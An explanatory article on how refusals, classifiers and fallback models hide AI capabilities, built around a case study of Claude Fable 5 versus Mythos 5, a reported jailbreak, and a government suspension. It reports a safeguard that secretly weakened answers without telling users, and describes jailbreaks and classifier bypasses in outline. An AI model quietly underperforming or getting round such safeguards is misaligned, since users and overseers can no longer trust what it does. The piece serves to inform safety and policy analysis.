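# How refusals and product safeguards hide dangerous AI capabilities from ordinary users

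## How safeguards stand between a user and a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models also learn a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security, some of which could help a person carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The companies that sell the assistants therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop misuse. These include training the model to decline some requests, placing filters around it, and setting rules about who may use which version.

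Safeguards also change what people see. A user who asks for something hazardous and gets a refusal learns how the product behaves, but not how much the model could have done. The model's underlying capability is what it can do when no safeguard interferes and testers try hard to bring it out. The refusal looks the same whether that capability is large or close to nil. Masking occurs when the capability exists and safeguards hide it from the user.

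### One request, step by step

Suppose someone with an ordinary subscription asks an assistant to write a working attack on a piece of server software.

Users are already subject to a usage policy that doesn't appear on the screen and that they probably never read. All use of Grok falls under such a policy, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs" and to suspend access, according to the wording quoted in *Anthropic Usage Policy* by the monitoring site ConductAtlas.

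On some products, the request then goes through a classifier, a separate automated system that scans the conversation and blocks what it classifies as hazardous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has classifiers on every request. They also cover whatever else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger one with text somebody else wrote, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. Classifiers miss some hazardous requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin of material that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely benign. A block is therefore weak evidence that the request was hazardous, and even weaker evidence of what the model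 would have answered.

When a classifier flags a request, the user may see a refusal or a paused conversation, depending on the product. Some developers instead use fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. On Opus 5, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. A user who overlooks the label will judge the stronger model by an answer it didn't write.

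Safeguards have not always come with a notice to the user. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cyber requates away from GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, only a test version of one client displayed a message about it, with the other clients due to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Anthropic at first gave no notice at all of one set of limits on Fable 5, which covered work that helps build other frontier language models. It made those limits visible in June 2026. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust.

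If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches a model that refusal training has taught to decline hazardous requests. When the model declines, the user sees a polite apology. xAI trains Grok first on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy, then by trial and reward on a mixture of benign and harmful queries. The stated aim is to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law while avoiding over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

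Refusals are more dependable in some settings than in others. In xAI's chat tests, the single-agent version of Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the requests that broke its policy, and about 1% when testers added jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it unblocks a whole class of tasks and narrow if it unblocks only one. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with tools, the violation rate was 30%, which someone who had only chatted with Grok would not have guessed.

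A newer variant of refusal training produces no refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that training on the apparent intent of a request is brittle, especially for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI instead trains on the safety of the output, so a dual-use question may get an accurate, high-level answer with the dangerous detail left out. xAI reports using similar techniques in certain domains. This is probably the hardest safeguard for a user to notice, since the reply looks complete.

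A classifier may also check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway, so the user sees only the beginning. Anthropic charges for the part that arrived.

Companies can also act against a user's account after a conversation. A user whose prompts appear to break the rules may get a warning. For API customers, the warning depends on how much violating traffic the whole account has produced, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The next step is suspension, and OpenAI can suspend an account temporarily or close it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These figures cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where the company does not offer its service, so they don't show how many people had asked for help with weapons or attacks.

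Legitimate users need a way round these safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that its cyber limits on GPT-6 Astra would also block some defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The usual remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science professionals. OpenAI has one called Daybreak, which takes effect only if the user is approved and their organisation also switches it on for the request. A vetted security tester and an ordinary subscriber can therefore ask the same model the same question about server software and get different answers, and the subscriber never sees the tester's.

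### Refusing and being unable

An AI assistant may respond "I can't help with that" because it lacks the ability or because it is declining to use it, and a user can't tell which from the words alone.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 made the effect of safeguards easy to see by printing answers from an early version of the model beside answers from the launch version. The early version gave substantive replies to harmful prompts that the launch version declined. Developers have since added classifiers and fallbacks outside the model, so refusal training now accounts for only part of the difference between a model with safeguards and one without. When developers publish a comparison, it tends to consist of scores. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) single out OpenAI's later system card for its o1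 model as an example.

To test capabilities that refusals hide, testers use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer keeps for testing and has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It need not be an earlier draft of the public model. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case no unrestricted version exists until someone builds one on purpose.

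Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model as it processes text, have looked at whether those numbers differ when a model can't answer and when it won't. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt asks for something that does not exist, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another asks for something comparable that is real and sensitive. The other two are near-copies that the model should answer. The researchers subtracted the model's internal state for each answerable prompt from its state for the matching refused prompt, then averaged the differences across the sets to get a "direction" for each kind of refusal.

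The two directions were largely the same. Across six models, their cosine similarity at the layer where they agreed best was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The overlap was uneven, though. A detector fitted to safety refusals also identified refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one fitted to refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

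*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the differences. The team compared eleven categories of refusal and found typical similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or missing information formed another. Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the apology. Both teams worked with small open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones. Still, the results give some reason not to infer a refusal's cause from its wording.

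### What a model registers about harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. The paper examines the internal states of three open models at the end of the user's instruction and again at the end of the whole input, after the formatting that the chat software adds. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were grouped with other harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, the states grouped instead by whether the model refused.

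Grouping shows only correlation, so the team added a causal test. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Shifting the model's internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Further training that made the models accept harmful requests barely changed the internal measure of harmfulness.

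Later papers support the separation and show some of its limits. *HARC* (2026) replicates it in five model families, in certain layers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that simple detectors could still tell harmful from harmless requests in three models whose refusals had collapsed. The detectors scored above 0.97 in the late layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers fitted a new detector to each version of each model, and they acknowledge that the result does not prove the original safety mechanism survived unchanged. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the work to reasoning models, where the account of refusal as a response to harm held in two of the four models tested.

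Findings also differ on how the two signals connect. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) finds that even a very large increase in harm recognition produces no additional refusal. Zhao and colleagues used a similar intervention and got refusals on up to 94% of harmless prompts with one Llama model, but far fewer with the other two models they tested. The teams isolated their directions differently, which may explain the different results, but calling the signals separate probably shouldn't be taken to mean that they are unconnected.

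These experiments provide limited evidence about hidden capability because they measure whether a model recognises a request as harmful, not whether it can fulfil the request. A model could correctly classify every question about nerve agents as harmful and still have no useful knowledge of nerve agents. The findings do show, at least for small models, that refusals can appear or disappear while the model's assessment of the request stays the same. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has the knowledge to answer.

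Only tests of knowledge can show what a model still knows. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the answers to hazardous questions when a special marker was present and to refuse the same questions without it. Without the marker, accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near 18%, although the training had deliberately taught the answers. They also found that models refused more selectively the more they still knew about the hazardous domain. If that holds at larger scale, developers have a practical reason to leave dangerous knowledge in a model and rely on refusals, because a model that knows the field can better distinguish dangerous questions from similar harmless ones.

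### Masked, absent, withheld, or not yet brought out

An assistant may fail to do something dangerous because of its safeguards, the model itself, the developer's release decision or the way it was tested. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses some of these explanations for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can restrict access to an existing capability, remove it after training, or prevent it from forming.

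Grok 4.20 is an example of a masked capability. xAI tested the model for hazards before applying safeguards. It scored 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, against a human baseline of 22%. In the public product, an input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The comparison with humans may overstate what the filter hides, because xAI thinks the baseline probably understates how well specialists do on their own topics. The test also doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other means, such as an internet search. Measuring uplift requires having people do the task.

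O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of an absent capability in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on dual-use biology, about 8% of the main training text under the stricter filter. The filtered models scored at chance on the version of the test that did not let them compare the answer options, with no apparent loss in unrelated subjects. Further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text did not bring them up to the level of an unfiltered model. Safeguards that other researchers apply after training failed with less than a tenth as much such training. Removing the safeguards from a filtered model would reveal little dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge is missing rather than hidden.

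Even so, the filtered models lacked only knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A search tool could therefore supply what filtering had removed, although the team notes that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits the uplift. Their models were also much less capable than frontier models; the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on a public biology benchmark.

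A capability is withheld when the public cannot use the model that has it. Before Fable 5, Anthropic gave models of its most capable class, such as Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small number of vetted partners. It cites the risk of large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons as the reason. Ordinary users could not send these models requests, so they never saw a refusal and based their impression of what AI could do on weaker models.

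Finally, a model may have a capability that no tester has yet brought out. Bowen and colleagues stress that testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or supporting software can later raise its performance. For example, xAI offers Grok 4.20 in a single-agent mode and in a mode where several agents work together, but it ran the hazard tests only on the single-agent mode. The published scores therefore don't show whether several agents would do better at virology or hacking than one.

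## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: one model with and without its safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and differ only in their safeguards. A helpful-only model usually differs from the public one in its training, which makes it harder to tell what causes a difference in their results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same training, so any difference in their results that is too large to be chance comes from the safeguards.

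Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, in its own apps and through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. It gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend critical software infrastructure. Members had been using the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the public launch, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this. The company also planned a version for a small number of biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cyber safeguards on.

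Glasswing members use Mythos 5 without the cyber filter, but the model keeps its refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos 5 is therefore not a helpful-only model, and any refusals during the cyber tests would have lowered its scores.

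### How a request ends up with a different model

Fable 5's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector like those researchers have fitted to the internal states of open models, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, the conversation goes to a language model trained as a classifier. Whether the filter blocks depends on both results. This design presumably saves money, since running a second language model on every conversation would cost far more than running a probe.

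To train the classifier, Anthropic altered exchanges that broke its cyber rules to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, because Anthropic thinks these make widespread abuse possible. The classifier deliberately covers dual-use work too, so it also blocks a good deal of legitimate security testing. Anthropic directs people who do that work to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, through a verification programme.

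In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically. By default, the API instead blocks the request and returns a reason, so the same question can produce a competent answer in the app and an error in a developer's program. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers or write their own code to try another model. If they opt in, the API's response records the switch, but their customers will see it only if the software displays it.

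Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI models, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). The biology classifier is especially broad. In the launch post, Anthropic says Fable will fall back on most biology and chemistry requests for now, because it preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones.

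### The cyber tests with the filter off

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 and published no separate scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fire so consistently on such tests that Fable's performance is "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8's scores are therefore the best available guide to what a Fable user would get.

The largest gap appeared in a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The model gets 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and must turn one into an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to make the program do what an attacker wants. It gets five attempts per category. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of the 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other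 defences that surround it in the real browser, so a success is not a complete break-in. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in the next version.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and divides the work of building an exploit into 16 steps, called flags, that software checks automatically. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags without further prompting, and 10.75 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early. It managed to run arbitrary code in more than half of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 flags. Anthropic warns that these results may not be comparable with scores other companies obtain under their own conditions.

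In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model has to find a flaw by itself in fully patched open-source software and then start to exploit it. Anthropic used about 830 starting points from 228 projects. Mythos 5 reached the top grade, taking over the program's flow of execution, on 13 of them, while Opus 4.8 never did. CyberGym is easier in one respect, because the model gets a description of a known vulnerability and only has to reproduce it. It has 1,507 tasks, and the model gets one attempt at each.

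| Test and measure | Mythos 5, filter off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average flags out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: able to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any memory-safety crash, or better | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: known vulnerability reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap tends to grow as the task gets closer to a working attack. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but it completed the Firefox exploit ten times as often. Fable's filter appears to hide about six percentage points of ability on CyberGym and about eighty on the Firefox test, so the estimate depends heavily on which skill is tested.

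Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, and no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available when DeepLearning.AI published *Behold Mythos!*, its report on the launch. The main outside evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the system card. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps to reach a goal.

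One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. It did not complete Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model AISI has tested has completed that range, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. It also did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, where it passed two of the seven milestones that involve the industrial equipment.

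AISI judges that the model can attack a small company network with weak security once inside it. AISI's cyber ranges probably make attacks look easier than they are, since they have no active defenders and nobody responds when the model sets off an alarm, but AISI also thinks the model would have done better if allowed to process more text. AISI reported no range scores for Opus 4.8, so these results are evidence of how capable the weights are, but not of how much capability a Fable user misses.

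Users can't tell from a block how capable the model is at the blocked task. Fable 5 would presumably block an attack on an industrial control system as readily as it blocks the Firefox task, and show the user the same notice. But the block hides a strong ability in the Firefox case and, as far as the failed ranges in AISI's test show, a fairly weak one in the industrial case.

### Three scores for the Firefox test

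The same weights can get at least three different scores on the Firefox test. The score is 88.4% with the filter off. It should be about 8.8% if the filter passes the task to Opus 4.8, and it is 0% if the filter blocks the task and the tester counts a block as a failure.

The 8.8% is Opus 4.8's score by itself, and Fable's score with fallback could be somewhat higher. On ExploitBench, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but only after an average of 27 turns. If fallback happens at that point in a Firefox attempt, Opus 4.8 takes over after the stronger model has already done some of the work. Anthropic's phrase "nearly identical" suggests that this earlier work doesn't help much, but the company hasn't published a Fable score that would confirm it.

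The 0% comes from cyber evaluations that Anthropic ran with Fable 5 in a mode that blocks responses instead of falling back. Anthropic writes in the launch post that the classifiers prevented Fable "from making any progress" on these tasks. Taken literally, that means a score of zero, which would mean 0% for working exploits on the Firefox test. The claim is harder to apply to ExploitBench, where a model can earn flags for early steps. Fable might have earned some during those 27 turns, and the safeguards missed three episodes. Anthropic also notes that nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these evaluations, so the result applies to a user who asks openly for help.

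Each score is useful for a different purpose. The 88.4% is relevant to a government worried that someone might steal the weights. The figure near 8.8% is relevant to someone who wants to know what an app subscriber can do with Fable, while a programmer who leaves the API on its default settings will get something close to zero. If the scores weren't labeled, a reader who saw 0% for Fable 5 beside 8.8% for Opus 4.8 would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was worse at hacking than its older one, even though the newer model without its safeguards succeeds about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

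### Where users see nearly the whole model

Outside the filtered subjects, the safeguards hide very little. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. Ordinary users could also see that Fable 5 was a large improvement on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% with its safeguards on, while Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

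Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all users, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. It based the 5% figure on "early data" and published it on launch day, so the sessions presumably came from customers with early access, who may not be typical users.

Even if the figure is right, it measures how often people ask about filtered subjects and how often the classifiers react, not how much ability the filter hides. Someone who uses Fable to draft contracts may never see a fallback, while a microbiologist may see one most days. People who expect a block may also stop asking, which would lower the rate without reducing the hidden ability.

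How often the safeguards trigger depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test that uses a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 therefore lost more than two thirds of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by falling back in about a fifth of the trials. Chance could explain part of that loss, since each model had only a few hundred trials. The flagged tasks may also have been the ones where Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 the most.

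Anthropic gives no separate Fable score on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. The test is meant to measure programming, but the cyber classifiers cover that kind of task, so they hide an ordinary skill as a side effect. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%.

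A standard test of over-refusal would miss most of this. Anthropic ran its test through the API with the classifiers and the switch to another model active, and Fable declined only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When Opus 4.8 answers a harmless biology question in Fable's place, the test counts it as a success because neither model refused, even though the user hasn't seen what Fable could do.

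Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The fallbacks for cyber and biology come with a notice, but Anthropic at first kept its safeguard on frontier AI development invisible. This safeguard covered tasks such as building the systems that train language models and designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical restriction would also affect the people most willing to break those terms.

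When this safeguard detected such a request, Fable answered instead of refusing or falling back, but Anthropic had made it less effective. The original wording of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), lists three possible methods. Anthropic could change the model's prompt, use steering vectors to shift its internal state in a chosen direction, or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that adjusts only a small number of parameters. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

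Anthropic disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page document, where it stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". A person who received a weakened answer therefore had no way of knowing it. This hides the model's ability more completely than a refusal does, because users who are refused at least know that the model might have been able to do more. Users who received a deliberately weakened answer would naturally conclude that Fable isn't very good at the task. A researcher who tested Fable on this kind of work would have made the same mistake and might have published it.

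The disclosure also gave people a reason to doubt answers that the safeguard had not weakened. When an answer about machine learning was poor, users could not check whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. The limit affected 0.03% of traffic, but it could make users suspicious of a much larger share.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research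 while weakening it for others.

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* says the constitution calls for Claude to help users "to the best of its ability" or else make clear where it is falling short. It argues that a system outside the model that secretly weakens its answers plausibly breaks that commitment, even if the model itself behaves exactly as it was trained to. Forethought proposes that companies take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as the documents that describe how it should behave.

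Anthropic backed down almost at once. By 10 June it had told reporters it would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it revised the system card. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cyber and biology requests do, and the API gives a reason when it blocks one. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly than one people can probe, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The visible replacement may therefore keep the stronger model from more people than the original did, but those people know when this happens.

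Secretly weakening a model without side effects also proved difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs that resembled distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs compared with the model without the safeguard.

### What changed in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released the next version on 1 September 2026, again in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1, the public model, now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, as Claude Opus 5, released in July, already did. Otherwise, Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's.

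The safeguards now draw the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. That is sensible if the June results are a guide, because the Mythos-class model had a smaller advantage in finding and reproducing flaws than in building exploits. Defenders also need to find flaws before they can fix them. Still, the change gives the public a meaningful improvement, since Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

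Fable 5.1 also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the underlying model had become more capable. Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, and it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the Firefox test and ExploitBench. The biology safeguards are unchanged from Fable 5.

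Some customers can now use the stronger model indirectly. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Claude Security is available to every customer on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan. These customers can see what the model finds in their own code, but they can't give it an open-ended hacking task, so they learn little about what it could do in an attack.

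## The suspension of Fable 5: what a reported jailbreak did and did not show

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign user. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. Since Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a good enough jailbreak could give any subscriber the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. How close this jailbreak came to doing so depends on what the model produced once the safeguard failed.

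### From the Amazon report to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was soon in contact with White House officials, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

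Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter that arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The letter was an export control directive, an order restricting foreign access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

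On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, before Fable 5 returned, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and users complained within days.

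### Who vouches for what

The government never explained its concern in detail publicly, so outsiders have to guess at its reasoning. Lutnick's letter contained no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and officials had by then described their evidence only verbally. They may have been concerned that Anthropic itself had treated these weights as too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and an outside team had got past those safeguards within days. No one could tell from one report how much further the same approach might go, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* similarly argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains, and cites the Fable case as an example.

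Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the output ordinary. In its own retests, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In its June statement, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It also warned that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

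If those retests are sound, they answer most of the concern about this particular report. But we have only Anthropic's word for them, and it reports them in two sentences without saying how many attempts each model had or how much it was told. Those details matter because confirming a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than finding it in unfamiliar code. A fair comparison would give every model the same code and instructions and count the successes, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this, though it may have.

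Anthropic mentioned only the identification of vulnerabilities in its 12 June post, and added the exploit demonstration in its 30 June post. It had first worked from a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and may simply have learned more between the two posts.

The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, though she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report" and that helping defenders find vulnerabilities is what the model was meant to do. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought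 Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Moussouris soon took a side, joining other security professionals in an open letter that asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. But unlike most commentators, she had read the report, and her description of its contents agrees with Anthropic's.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. The judgement Anthropic reports is about how hard the safeguards are to break. It doesn't cover whether Kimi K2.7 or Haiku 4.5 could match the output in the Amazon report.

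The lifting of the controls doesn't settle that either, because the government acted after Anthropic had blocked the reported behaviour. Officials who still considered the original finding serious could have made the same decision. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners wider early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, which could let officials run such comparisons themselves next time.

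### When a jailbreak reveals a hidden capability

If Anthropic's retests are right, the Amazon report showed that people could get around one of Fable's safeguards, but it revealed nothing about the ability those safeguards hide. A model's output shows the minimum it can do. If weaker public models can produce the same output, that output does not show that the stronger model is more capable.

A jailbreak reveals hidden capability only when the output goes beyond what people can get from freely available tools. For Fable 5, that might mean completing Firefox exploits at anything like the rate Mythos 5 did with its cyber filter off, since Opus 4.8 rarely completed one. Reproducing a few simple, known flaws falls well short of this.

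Two models can produce the same output but differ in how reliably they produce it. If Fable found a flaw on the first attempt and Kimi K2.7 needed fifty, both models could find it, but an attacker would much prefer Fable. Nothing in the published accounts suggests such a gap, but only success rates could rule it out.

A trivial jailbreak doesn't show that the hidden ability is limited, any more than it shows that the ability is strong. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts that the jailbreak was minor at most, while admitting that it has very limited knowledge of the specifics, and then says that fears of a fundamentally more capable AI seem "unjustified for now". The jailbreak can't support that conclusion, because evidence of the ability's strength and limits has to come from tests with the filter off.

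### Four criteria for severity

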